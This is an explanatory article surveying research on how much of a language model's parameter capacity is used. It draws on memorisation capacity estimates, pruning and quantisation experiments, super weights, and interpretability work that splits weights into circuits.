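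A cleverer design cannot store more bits in a parameter than the parameter's precision allows. Basareh and colleagues cite a theorem by Kajitsuka and Sato under which about √*N* parameters are enough to memorise *N* facts. A million random yes-or-no facts carry a million bits, so about 1,000 parameters would have to hold roughly 1,000 bits each, which is impossible with 16-bit weights.

A model can have spare capacity without having idle weights, as the three-weight model showed. In the construction by Garcia and colleagues, every fact adds a little to nearly every entry of B, so even a layer at a tenth of its capacity would have hardly any idle weights. The same weights could still store many more facts before the layer began to confuse one answer with another.

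### From capacity to fullness

Morris and colleagues take Llama 3 8B as their example of a modern model. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold

8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes

This capacity is about one bit for every 520 of the model's 15 trillion training tokens, so the model can't have stored more than a small fraction of its training text word for word. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical loss of around 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, per token. At that loss, the information in the training text that the model fails to predict would be about 1,500 times its capacity.

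A model trained on far more text than it can hold may still have spare capacity. The capacity figures come from experiments in which models saw thousands of repetitions of data that contained only facts to memorise. In web text, a rule of grammar takes few bits to store and helps to predict billions of sentences. Most of the remaining detail appears once or a handful of times, too rarely for a model to store much of it. In the experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, cutting the number of exposures from 1,000 to 100 halved the stored bits.

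Useless text in the training data also reduces how much useful knowledge a model stores. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven tokens of junk with each useful one, models stored 20 times fewer useful facts after 100 exposures, but only 1.3 times fewer after 1,000. Starting every useful passage with a special token, much as a web address might identify a Wikipedia page, reduced the 20-fold drop at 100 exposures to a 2-fold drop. A model can therefore finish training well below its maximum capacity even when the text contains more than enough knowledge to fill it. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a model with 7 billion parameters could hold at 2 bits per parameter.

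*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that larger transformers memorise random sequences after fewer presentations, and that large ones can do so after a single presentation. Training on some random sequences also reduces the number of presentations needed for new ones. A large model that picks up a new fact quickly may be a faster learner, so its speed doesn't prove that it has spare capacity.

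A model can also keep improving after it is full. Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with real, deduplicated web text. The models memorised individual passages until the dataset exceeded their capacity. With more text, they memorised less of each passage and became better at predicting passages they had never seen. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room for every passage has to store what the passages have in common. If so, a full model learns something new by replacing memorised details with shared patterns.

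*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that structured knowledge takes up much of a model's capacity, and that the capacity left for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the number of parameters. The argument is theoretical, meant to justify a modelling assumption, and does not establish how much of the capacity structured knowledge fills.

### Estimating how full trained models are

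Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct estimate in *Requential Coding*. They look for the shortest message from which a receiver could rebuild a trained model. They compress the training rather than the finished weights, because compressing the weights would waste bits.

The sender and the receiver start with identical copies of an untrained model, the student. At each step, the student generates candidate training texts from its own predictions. The sender also has a more advanced model, the teacher, and uses it to choose one candidate so that the chosen texts look like the teacher's output. The receiver can generate the same candidates from a shared random seed, so the sender only has to send the number of the chosen one. Both copies of the student then train on that text and remain identical.

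The message is long only where the teacher and the student disagree. Suppose the next token must be "yes" or "no", and the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 while the student gives it 0.1. The average cost is

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.9) ≈ 2.5 bits

Once the student also gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, sending the token takes almost no bits. An older method, prequential coding, sends the actual training text and would still need about 0.47 bits for every such token, because the token stays partly unpredictable however good the student becomes.

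For models trained at the budget-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the message was around 1 bit per parameter, and less in larger models. Such a model would be about 28 percent full if its capacity is 3.6 bits per parameter, and half full if it is 2 bits. A better code might shorten the message, which would lower both percentages. However, the student learns from the teacher's output and may miss rare details that an ordinary model learns from real text, so an ordinary model could hold somewhat more. The percentages also divide a description length by a capacity for random data, which are slightly different quantities.

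Qiu and colleagues say that modern models typically finish training far below their capacity. Their results support this for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, but many models are trained on far more. Storing one bit per parameter after 20 tokens per parameter works out to 0.05 bits per token. If a model kept storing information at that rate, it would reach 3.6 bits per parameter after 72 tokens per parameter. The true rate must fall as the model improves, so reaching the limit would take more tokens than that, but nobody has measured how many. Llama 3 405B, trained on 39 tokens per parameter, may well have plenty of spare capacity, but whether Llama 3 8B does, at 1,875, is an open question.

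How full a model is also depends on its size, not only on the number of training tokens per parameter. Finzi and colleagues studied models from the Pythia family, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at points in training where each had seen about 20 tokens per parameter. The information the models had absorbed grew more slowly than their size, so at the same ratio, a larger model is proportionally less full.

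Another approach is to test models on obscure facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, asking for facts such as the founding year of a minor institution or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. A model can't work out such answers, so it has to store them. Even when it can guess the era, a founding year has about 500 plausible values, so storing it takes about 9 bits.

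Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, and size explained 91 percent of the variation. Li uses this relationship to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. The estimates are rough, with a 90 percent range of about a factor of three in either direction. They are also too low for models that refuse to answer some of the questions.

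The score is weak evidence of how full a model is. If every model were a quarter full, larger ones would still give more correct answers, and scores would rise with size in the same way. The trend over time is more informative, because scores have barely changed. Among 100 open models with known release dates, Li found no statistically detectable improvement in newer models over older ones of the same size, even though small models have improved quickly on tests of reasoning. Developers have meanwhile trained small models on much more text. If the older ones had a lot of free capacity, the newer ones would probably have learned extra facts from that text. The flat scores may therefore mean that small models have been close to full for some time. Alternatively, developers may have devoted the extra training to code and mathematics, or filtered out the pages that contain obscure facts.

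Mixture-of-experts models store facts even in weights that are idle for most tokens. In Li's results, these models' scores follow the total number of parameters more closely than the number used for any one token. Allen-Zhu and Li had found something similar in their experiments with biographies, where models with 32 experts used only 8.8 percent of their weights at a time but lost only a factor of 1.3 in capacity.

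### Why spare digits are not spare capacity

Computers usually store each weight in 16 bits, far more than the 2 to 4 bits of information it can hold in these experiments. The difference is not necessarily spare capacity for learning. Finn's *In search of wasted bits* measured the entropy of the stored weights in many open models, which is the smallest average number of bits needed to record each weight exactly.

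Weights stored in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, carried about 10.6 bits of information each. One bit gives the sign of the weight and seven give its precise digits, and these eight are almost fully used. The other eight bits set the scale, roughly whether a weight is near 0.01 or near 100. Most weights in a trained model have similar sizes, so these bits carry only about 2.6 bits of information. Narrower formats waste a smaller share of their storage. Weights in 8-bit formats carry about 6.5 bits, and 4-bit formats use about 93 percent of their storage.

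The unused 5.4 bits come from the file format, and compression software could remove them without changing any weights. The other 10.6 bits do not measure knowledge, because a network with random starting weights also has high entropy although it has learned nothing. Qiu and colleagues make a similar point about a model with billions of parameters that has trained on only a few examples. Its weights look complicated and can be rounded only so far, but the random seed and the examples are enough to rebuild it, so a short message could describe the whole model.

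Tolerance of rounding is an equally poor guide to spare capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li took models that already held about 2 bits per parameter, the most they had managed to store, and found that rounding the weights from 16 bits to 8 lost almost nothing. So a commercial model that survives 8-bit rounding doesn't necessarily have room for more. Rounding to 4 bits left only 0.7 bits of facts per parameter, although 4 bits would in principle be enough to hold 2, so the information is evidently not packed neatly into the leading digits of each weight.

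Training can't do much with extra digits either, as Morris and colleagues found with their 32-bit weights.

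## What can be deleted from a trained model

Deleting weights seems to be a more direct test of how much of a model is used than counting bits. If a model still predicts text well with half its weights set to zero, that half apparently contributed little to its predictions. In published results for language models, the share of weights that can be deleted ranges from about half to 99 percent, because researchers choose the weights in different ways, may or may not retrain the model afterwards, and accept very different losses in performance.

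### How researchers choose what to delete

The simplest method, magnitude pruning, ranks the weights by absolute value and sets the smallest to zero. But a weight's effect also depends on the size of its input, so Wanda ranks weights by their absolute value multiplied by the typical size of their input. SparseGPT deletes weights from one layer at a time and adjusts the remaining ones so that the layer's output on sample text changes as little as possible.

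It is also possible to estimate directly how much each deletion would raise the loss. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, start from the standard approximation for a small change Δw in the weights:

ΔL ≈ gᵀΔw + ½ ΔwᵀHΔw

Here g is the gradient and H is the Hessian. The gradient should be close to zero at the end of training, so the first term drops out. Deleting weight *i* changes it by −wᵢ. Ignoring interactions between weights then gives a score called second-order saliency:

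sᵢ = ½ Hᵢᵢ wᵢ²

For the three-weight model from earlier, the formula gives 1 for b and 0.00025 for c, which is exactly how much the loss rises when each is deleted alone. But the formula underestimates the effect of deleting a and b together. Each scores 1, yet deleting both raises the loss by 4 rather than 2, because neither remains to partly make up for the other's deletion.

Calculating the Hessian of a large model takes too much computation, so Jang and colleagues replace Hᵢᵢ with a running average of the weight's squared gradient, which the usual training algorithm already keeps. The resulting scores can be compared across the whole network, whereas weight sizes can't, because some matrices have smaller weights than others. Deleting the smallest weights across the whole network removes nearly all of some attention matrices.

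Deleting single weights leaves scattered zeros, and most chips multiply by zero as slowly as by any other number. So engineers who want a faster model delete larger parts, such as a neuron with all its incoming and outgoing weights. *Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of choosing which neurons to delete, for example by how strongly they respond to sample text.

A whole layer can be deleted because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so without it the stream passes unchanged to the next layer. One method tries removing different runs of consecutive layers and deletes the run whose removal raises the loss least. Other methods remove only the attention half or the neuron half of a layer, and *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) uses some of these for comparison.

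Retraining the surviving weights can repair much of the damage caused by deleting the others. Researchers usually measure this damage in perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a rise from P₁ to P₂ adds ln(P₂/P₁) nats to the loss. The intact Llama 2 7B has a perplexity of 5.47 on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles. When Jang and colleagues deleted 95 percent of its weights in one pass with SparseGPT, perplexity rose to 5,619 and the model was useless. Retraining the remaining weights on 524 million tokens brought perplexity down to 18.75.

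Deleting the weights gradually during the same amount of training reduced it further, to 13.48. The schedule deletes weights quickly at first and then more slowly. With a target of 95 percent, it has deleted 83 percent of the weights halfway through the deletion phase. The model continues to train after the last deletion.

### Why wider networks need more weights

Researchers found long ago that they could delete about 90 percent of an image network's weights and retrain the rest with little loss of accuracy. The Alignment Forum post *exploring the lottery ticket hypothesis* describes a small image network that performed almost identically with 3.6 percent of its weights.

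Image networks need many more weights if they are not retrained after deletion, and the number depends on how many they started with. In *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*, Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024) trained networks of different widths to recognise handwritten digits, stopping each at the same loss. They then deleted the smallest weights in steps of 2 percent until accuracy had fallen by 5 percent.

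A network of the default width had 266,200 weights and needed about 43 percent of them, or 115,000. A network five times as wide, with 1.93 million weights, needed 32 percent, or about 622,000. It would have needed only 6 percent if the task required a fixed number of weights. The smallest network reached the same loss with only 23,920 weights in total, so the widest network had evidently spread its solution over far more weights than the task required.

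The same happened in other designs. Residual networks, which classify photographs and, like transformers, add each layer's output to a running total, needed about 54 percent of their weights at both the default width and twice that width. Schoots and colleagues add that earlier pruning results for language models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters are similar.

Deletion without retraining is a poor measure of spare capacity, because a network may fail when it loses half its weights even though a much smaller network could perform the same task.

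### Results for large language models

About half the weights of a large language model can be deleted in one pass with only a small rise in perplexity. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) reports a perplexity of 5.88 for Llama 2 7B at 50 percent deletion, using a method that also adjusts the remaining weights. Jang and colleagues measured 5.47 for the intact model, so the increase in loss is 0.07 nats. The real increase may be larger, because models score better on longer test passages and the two tests may have used different lengths. Perplexity rises quickly beyond 50 percent deletion, and the best result at 65 percent in the same comparison was 7.94.

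Jang and colleagues deleted up to 99 percent of the parameters by removing them gradually and retraining the model. The table shows the rise in loss on C4, a large collection of web text, calculated from their perplexities. The training ratios are based on about 2 trillion training tokens for the Llama 2 models and 36 trillion for the Qwen3 models.

| Model | Training tokens per parameter | 70% deleted in one pass | 70% deleted, with retraining | 90% deleted, with retraining | 99% deleted, with retraining |
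|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 154 | 1.15 nats | 0.28 nats | 0.63 nats | 1.28 nats |
| Llama 2 7B | 286 | 1.41 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 1.11 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4,500 | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 1.04 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9,000 | 1.05 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.02 |

Deleting 99 percent of the weights in Llama 2 7B leaves about 70 million and raises its loss on C4 from 2.0 to 3.1 nats. The pruned model still writes recognisable text, but Jang and colleagues found that their pruned models were only slightly better than ordinary small models with about as many weights. Most of the large model's advantage is therefore lost, so the recognisable text is not strong evidence that the deleted weights were idle.

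Deleting large parts of a model, such as whole layers, does more damage than deleting as many weights individually. Xu and colleagues trained a model with the design of Llama 3.1 8B on 200 billion tokens, deleted half of it in various ways, and retrained the rest on 50 billion tokens. Deleting single weights with Wanda gave a perplexity of 8.37 on WikiText-2, while deleting 16 of the 32 layers gave 9.41. When they deleted 30 layers, the remaining two were hardly a better starting point for further training than random weights.

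*TraceNAS* (2026) reports that when Llama 2 7B was cut to 2.7 billion parameters and retrained on 50 billion tokens, its average score on eight benchmarks fell from 70.2 to 63.1 percent. Its scores on three sets of science questions fell by 2.5 to 8.1 points. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, its score fell from 77.7 to 62.4 percent, about the same as always answering yes.

### How much damage is acceptable

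A rise of 0.07 nats looks negligible, but developers pay a lot for improvements of that size. The experiments by Xu and colleagues allow a rough conversion. They trained a network with half its weights fixed at zero from scratch, first on 50 billion tokens and then, in a separate run, on 250 billion. Perplexity was 10.66 after the short run and 8.57 after the long one. Five times the computing power therefore bought

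ln(10.66/8.57) = 0.218 nats

If each further factor of five buys the same amount, a rise in loss corresponds to dividing the training compute by

5^(rise/0.218)

Deleting 50 percent of Llama 2 7B's parameters raised its loss by 0.072 nats, which corresponds to cutting its training from 2 trillion tokens to 1.2 trillion, a 1.7-fold cut in compute. At 70 percent deletion with retraining, perplexity on the same Wikipedia articles rose from 5.47 to 7.52, or 0.318 nats, which corresponds to a tenfold cut in compute.

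These figures probably understate the damage from deletion. Llama 2 was trained on eight times as much text as the longest run in the comparison, and extra text improves a model less the longer it has been trained. Recovering 0.07 nats after such a long run would take more than 1.7 times as much text.

That argument favours the view that most weights are useful, but a comparison with smaller models makes it less clear what deletion can show. The model that Xu and colleagues pruned with Wanda reached a perplexity of 8.37 after a total of 250 billion tokens. The network that lacked half its weights from the start reached 8.57 on the same text, only 0.024 nats worse. A network can thus do nearly as well without ever having had those weights. Likewise, in the formula by Hoffmann and colleagues, halving a model's size raises only one of the three terms of the loss. So a model that still performs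 well after losing half its weights may have been using all of them for small improvements.

Average loss can also barely change when a model loses a particular ability. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on an obscure fact, and deletion reduces the model's probability for the right token from 0.9 to 0.09. The model now gets nearly all of those facts wrong. The loss on those tokens rises by 2.3 nats, but the average loss rises by only 0.0023.

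*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that perplexity can miss failures on tasks that require knowledge. It also cites a 2026 study by Duan in which rounding the weights of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to 7 bits degraded 18.7 percent of its active features, even though perplexity improved slightly.

Multiple-choice tests can miss severe damage that perplexity detects. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) deleted two specially chosen weights from the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo. Its perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, an increase of 8.4 nats in loss, and it could no longer write. But it still got 60.5 percent of the questions right on ARC-Easy, a school science test, compared with 73.3 percent before the deletion and about 25 percent for guessing. The model only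 has to give the right answer a higher probability than the three wrong ones, which it can do even when all four probabilities are very low.

Jang and colleagues found that heavy deletion also hurt their models on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and NQ-Open, a set of factual questions without multiple-choice answers. The ranking of methods can depend on the test. Among the models that Xu and colleagues cut in half, the one that had lost neurons and attention heads had the lowest perplexity, 7.97, but it averaged 66.5 percent on benchmarks, compared with 68.1 percent for the model pruned with Wanda.

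### Undertrained models or lenient standards

Sceptics say that researchers who report that most of a language model's parameters can be deleted either tested undertrained models, which had not yet filled their capacity, or accepted too large a drop in performance. On this view, some of a well-trained model's parameters are unused, but far from a large majority.

The lenient-standards explanation fits the results well. Deleting 70 percent of the weights raised the loss by at least 0.28 nats in every model in the table, even with retraining. By the conversion above, a rise of that size is equivalent to several times the original training compute.

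Undertraining is a weaker explanation. Qwen3 4B trained on 9,000 tokens per parameter, about 60 times as many as Llama 2 13B, but its performance fell by almost the same amount at 70 percent deletion with retraining. In one pass, it fell slightly less. The comparison is imperfect because the two families differ in design and split text into tokens differently. The retraining also used general web text, which may have made the Qwen3 models better suited to the test and hidden some of the damage from deletion.

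Comparisons within a model family give the sceptics more support. Llama 2 7B was trained on more tokens per parameter than Llama 2 13B, and one-pass deletion damaged it more. The same is true of Qwen3 4B compared with Qwen3 8B. But in both pairs the model with more tokens per parameter is also the smaller one, so either difference could be responsible.

Quantisation is a cleaner test because researchers can train the same architecture on different amounts of text, then round the weights to the same precision. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) reports that rounding did more damage as the number of training tokens grew, at every model size, and less damage to larger models trained on the same number of tokens. With enough tokens per parameter, or coarse enough rounding, further pretraining made the rounded model worse. The proposed explanation is that longer training packs more information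 into the weights, so disturbing them destroys more of it.

These results are what one would expect if large models trained on modest amounts of text have spare capacity and small, overtrained ones have little. But a full model is not necessarily fragile, since Allen-Zhu and Li's small models were full and still tolerated rounding to 8 bits. A network might also become fragile well before it reaches its storage limit, because training makes the loss more sharply curved. Either a lack of spare capacity or this sharper curvature could also explain Springer and colleagues' finding that longer pretraining can leave a model worse after fine-tuning.

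Gupta and colleagues found a case where the larger model was more fragile. They studied Pythia models, which were all trained on the same text, so the 12-billion-parameter model had about 29 times fewer training tokens per parameter than the 410-million-parameter one. If fewer tokens per parameter meant more spare capacity, damage should have affected the larger model less.

Researchers gave a small and a large model sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Certain attention heads find the right name earlier in the sentence and raise its score. The researchers switched off enough of these heads to reduce the score difference between "Mary" and "John" by 0.5 units. The small model recovered completely, but the large model's score difference remained 0.38 units below its original value.

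Most of the small model's recovery came from other heads that normally lower the right name's score. When the signal for "Mary" weakened, they lowered it less. These heads reduced the difference by about 1.1 units in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so the large model had less to gain when their effect weakened. The small model could therefore recover without a spare copy of the damaged circuit.

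This result concerns one circuit and one kind of sentence, though the trend also appeared in another model family, OPT. It shows that ablation can underestimate how much a network normally uses a part. If researchers had measured only the small model's final answer, they would have classed those attention heads as unnecessary, even though the heads contribute to that answer whenever the model is intact.

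### Super weights

Deleting a single weight from a large model usually has no visible effect, but a few weights are exceptions. Researchers at Apple found that removing one particular weight from Llama 7B destroyed its ability to write coherent text. Removing such a weight raised perplexity about a thousandfold and reduced benchmark accuracy to chance. Removing thousands of other unusual weights, including larger ones, did little harm.

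They called these exceptions super weights. Nearly all the models they listed have between one and six, always in the matrices that carry the neurons' output back to the stream and usually in early layers. Each one produces an extremely large number in the stream, which stays almost constant through the later layers whatever the text. Without the super weight, the model gives far too much probability to common words such as "the". The number is so large that one run of the model is enough to locate the weight.

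Subramanian and colleagues report that super weights are not universal, but their experiments don't establish this. When they deleted the weights that Apple had listed for five models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, all five collapsed. In five other models, they deleted the two largest weights from the same kind of matrix, which had no measurable effect. Apple's researchers had already found that size does not identify super weights, so the second test can't show whether those five models have any. Subramanian and colleagues also did not search them for the large, constant numbers that reveal a super weight.

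Super weights show that a weight's importance is different from the amount of information it stores. A 16-bit weight can hold at most 16 bits, however much damage deleting it does. Presumably the rest of the network has come to depend on the constant number that the super weight supplies. The tests did not retrain the other weights, so they don't show whether retraining could compensate for the deletion.

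An important weight isn't necessarily a good place to store something new. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only weights chosen as super weights on science questions, accuracy fell to chance level. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model raised accuracy from 60.7 to 64.2 percent, although they ran this comparison only once.

### A few percent of the model per prediction

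*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) reports that each prediction runs through only a few percent of a language model's components, whatever the model's size. A component is either one neuron or one channel of an attention head (one of the numbers that the head moves between positions), rather than a single parameter.

Oskin calculated how much each component directly raised or lowered the score of the predicted token. In a 12-layer model with 46,080 components, the 53 strongest typically accounted for 90 percent of the net effect. Most components have small effects that largely cancel out. If effects are added by size, regardless of direction, reaching 90 percent of the total takes about 24,000 components, or half the model.

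The strongest components depend on others that supply their inputs. Tracing these connections backwards picked out 1 to 3 percent of the model for each prediction. This share did not grow with model size across twelve models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters.

This is closest to the first test of whether a weight is used, which is whether it affects the output on one particular input, but it is stricter because a component outside the 1 to 3 percent can still affect the output. Oskin kept only the main contributors at the position of the prediction, typically 57 of them, and set the others there to zero. The predicted token's lead over the next-highest-scoring token shrank by about 10.8 units of score. This was still a large effect, though much smaller than the 36.2 units lost when the same number of random components remained.

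Different components matter for different predictions. Over 1.5 million predictions, 85.9 percent of the components in the 12-layer model were among the main contributors at least once, so nearly the whole network affects the output on some input. Oskin also found that about three quarters of what a typical layer adds to the residual stream is a fixed transformation of the stream's existing contents, and attributes this transformation mainly to components other than the main contributors.

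The experiments did not retrain the model, so they can't show whether fewer components could do the same work. They also don't show how many weights each component needs. A neuron in the 12-layer model has 768 incoming and 768 outgoing weights, and it counts as one component whether it needs all of them or only a few.

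## How much of a network its circuits occupy

A circuit need not be made up of whole neurons, attention heads or layers, which are units of the network's design. It might use a few of the weights in each of 50 neurons while other circuits use the rest. Some researchers therefore try to split the weights themselves into mechanisms and count them.

### Splitting weight matrices into parts

In May 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published a method for doing this in a language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents:

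W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each subcomponent measures how much of one direction, v, its input contains, and writes that amount of another direction, u. A matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns has 589,824 entries, but a subcomponent of that matrix can be specified with 1,536 numbers, 768 for each direction. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of subcomponents that can add up to it, which here is at most 768. The method may use more than that, because superposition lets a matrix serve more mechanisms than it has dimensions.

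There are endless ways to split a matrix like this, so training has to find a useful one. A second network observes the model's internal activity and gives every subcomponent an importance *g* between 0 and 1 at each token position. Training pushes these importances towards zero, so that the model needs few subcomponents for any one token. It also checks that the model can do without the others, by multiplying each subcomponent by

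m = g + (1 − g) × r

where *r* can be anything from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays fully on. One with an importance of 0 can be off, on or anywhere in between, and the model's predictions should stay nearly the same in every case.

Subcomponents count as unneeded only if they can be switched off in any combination, because some cancel each other out. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a number in the stream and another subtracts 5. Switching both off changes nothing, so a test that only switches off all the supposedly unneeded subcomponents at once would miss them. Switching off just one changes the output, so a test that allows any combination counts both as needed.

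An earlier version of the method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), chose *r* at random. Bushnaq and colleagues found this too lenient for language models, because a search for the most damaging values of *r* could make the predictions worse than random ones. They now train with both random values and harmful ones found by an adversarial search. They also penalise subcomponents that the model needs often, which makes the method less likely to combine two unrelated circuits in one subcomponent.

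### Ten thousand mechanisms in a small model

The analysed model is a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, trained on about 52 billion tokens, or 780 per parameter. The decomposition covers the 28 million weights in the 24 matrices of its attention and neuron layers. It excludes the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back.

The method had 38,912 slots for subcomponents and used about a quarter of them. Bushnaq and colleagues call these 9,972 subcomponents alive, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. The model needed 205 of them, or 2.1 percent, at a typical token position.

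The number of live slots does not seem to depend on the total number of slots. When the researchers repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many slots, the number of live ones stayed about the same, and so did the quality of the result. By contrast, transcoders, an older method that approximates the neuron layers with a large dictionary of simple functions, yielded more functions as the dictionary grew, partly because broad functions split into narrower ones.

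To judge whether 10,000 is a lot for a model of this size, we can compare it with the largest total rank its 24 matrices could have. Each matrix has a rank of at most 768, so the total is at most 24 × 768 = 18,432. This comparison is rough and does not come from the paper.

| Layer | Maximum total rank | Subcomponents alive | Alive relative to rank | Needed per token position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
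| First | 4,608 | 3,709 | 80% | 44.6 |
| Second | 4,608 | 848 | 18% | 18.9 |
| Third | 4,608 | 1,943 | 42% | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 4,608 | 3,472 | 75% | 92.0 |
| All | 18,432 | 9,972 | 54% | 205.0 |

The second layer's query matrix, which helps determine what the attention heads attend to, stands out for having only 15 subcomponents alive. A matrix made of 15 such parts has a rank of at most 15, so it can be specified with 15 × (768 + 768 − 15) = 22,815 numbers, or 3.9 percent of the number of entries it actually has. If the other 96 percent really is unused, training left this matrix with a lot of spare capacity, even though the model saw about 40 times as much text per parameter as the budget rule recommends.

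However, the comparison with rank is only suggestive. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, so the 3,709 in the first layer might all lie within far fewer directions, and a matrix with no room left could have more subcomponents alive than its rank. The count also depends on the training penalties. If the penalty on frequent use is too weak, the method tends to find fewer subcomponents, each serving several purposes. In the discussion under the LessWrong post *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of the researchers says that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer that all run on every token. It would then count too few mechanisms.

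The individual subcomponents are also not very stable across runs. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the method from several random starting points and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run. The average similarity was 0.28, where 1 means identical and untrained subcomponents score 0.01. They suspect that a network may have many equally valid decompositions.

### What the count leaves out

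More seriously, the subcomponents the model supposedly needs don't reproduce its full performance. To measure the shortfall, Bushnaq and colleagues found the point in the original training run where the model had the same loss as these subcomponents.

| What is switched on | Loss in nats | Share of pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
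| The needed ones, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 82 percent comes from switching on all 38,912 subcomponents, including about 29,000 that count as dead, so it doesn't show that the 9,972 alive ones are enough. Some of the missing rank in the second layer may matter.

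With only the needed subcomponents switched on, the loss rises by 0.23 nats, to a level the model had reached after 12 percent of its training. Switching the others on at random strengths recovers 0.10 nats, so together they must do something useful. Much of what a model learns late in training is probably fine details that each lower the loss very slightly. A method that looks for a short list of needed parts is likely to drop these details, although they may fill a network's last free capacity.

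However, the method doesn't train the needed subcomponents to work well alone. Bushnaq and colleagues say that training for this would easily give almost perfect results on that test, but the subcomponents could then imitate the model's output without matching its internal workings.

The unneeded subcomponents can also do harm. After searching for the worst combination for 20 steps, the adversary could change the model's predictions only moderately (a divergence of 0.83), but after 320 steps it could ruin them (a divergence of 40). Bushnaq and colleagues would not expect even a perfect decomposition to survive every attack, because inactive circuits each add a little noise that normally cancels out. An adversary can switch off just the ones whose noise points one way, so the remaining noise no longer cancels.

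### Six parts or 150

A single circuit's size depends heavily on what it has to withstand. After "The princess lost", the small model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that raise this to 0.895 when only they are active. Four of them carry the information that the princess is female to the position of "lost", and the other two respond to the verb by making a pronoun more likely. Deleting one of the four from the intact model changes its top prediction to "his".

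A set of 150 subcomponents could withstand an adversary that controlled the rest of the network, although the probability of "her" still dropped to 0.443. With only the six subcomponents that seemed to make up the circuit, the probability fell below 0.0005. Many of the extra subcomponents probably suppress other continuations that the rest of the network would otherwise make more likely. For the altered sentence "The prince lost", the researchers found a set of 160, which shared 95 subcomponents with the set of 150.

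Researchers who look for the smallest circuit that gives the right answer may therefore underestimate how much of a network a behaviour involves. Bushnaq and colleagues believe this problem affects much of the research on circuits.

The subcomponents seem to capture real structure. The researchers made the model complete emoticons as surprised faces by rewriting what one subcomponent adds to the stream, though ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, fine-tuned a single subcomponent.

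### Networks that are nearly all zeros

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained networks whose circuits are easy to see, rather than splitting up an ordinary network. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks, each with two possible next tokens. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze the rest of the network at its average activity.

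The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. The two neurons and the two attention channels in the circuit have 41 connections in all, so other computations presumably share these parts and use the remaining 32 connections, even though the network is so sparse.

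For the same tasks, circuits in ordinary networks with the same overall loss needed about 16 times as many connections. These networks evidently spread simple behaviours over many more weights than necessary, like the image networks Schoots and colleagues studied.

When Gao and colleagues made the weights sparser without enlarging the network, its predictions got worse, so 15 out of 16 connections in an ordinary network are not necessarily free. A sparse network compensates by being larger, and the choice of which weights are zero also carries information. With one weight in 1,000 in use, specifying the positions takes up to 11.4 bits per nonzero weight, about three times what Morris and colleagues could store in an ordinary weight. An ordinary network the same size as the sparse one would have 1,000 times as many adjustable weights and could presumably learn much more.

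Some evidence suggests that ordinary models compute similar things less tidily. The sparse model counts open brackets by averaging a signal over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model choose the wrong closing bracket. Long lists did cause this error, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same kind of mistake. But sparse networks are extremely inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

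### Counting neurons in larger models

In ordinary large models, a behaviour can depend on relatively few neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). For example, the model should choose "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". They estimated each neuron's effect on the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs, then kept the neurons with the largest estimated effects and froze the others at their average activity.

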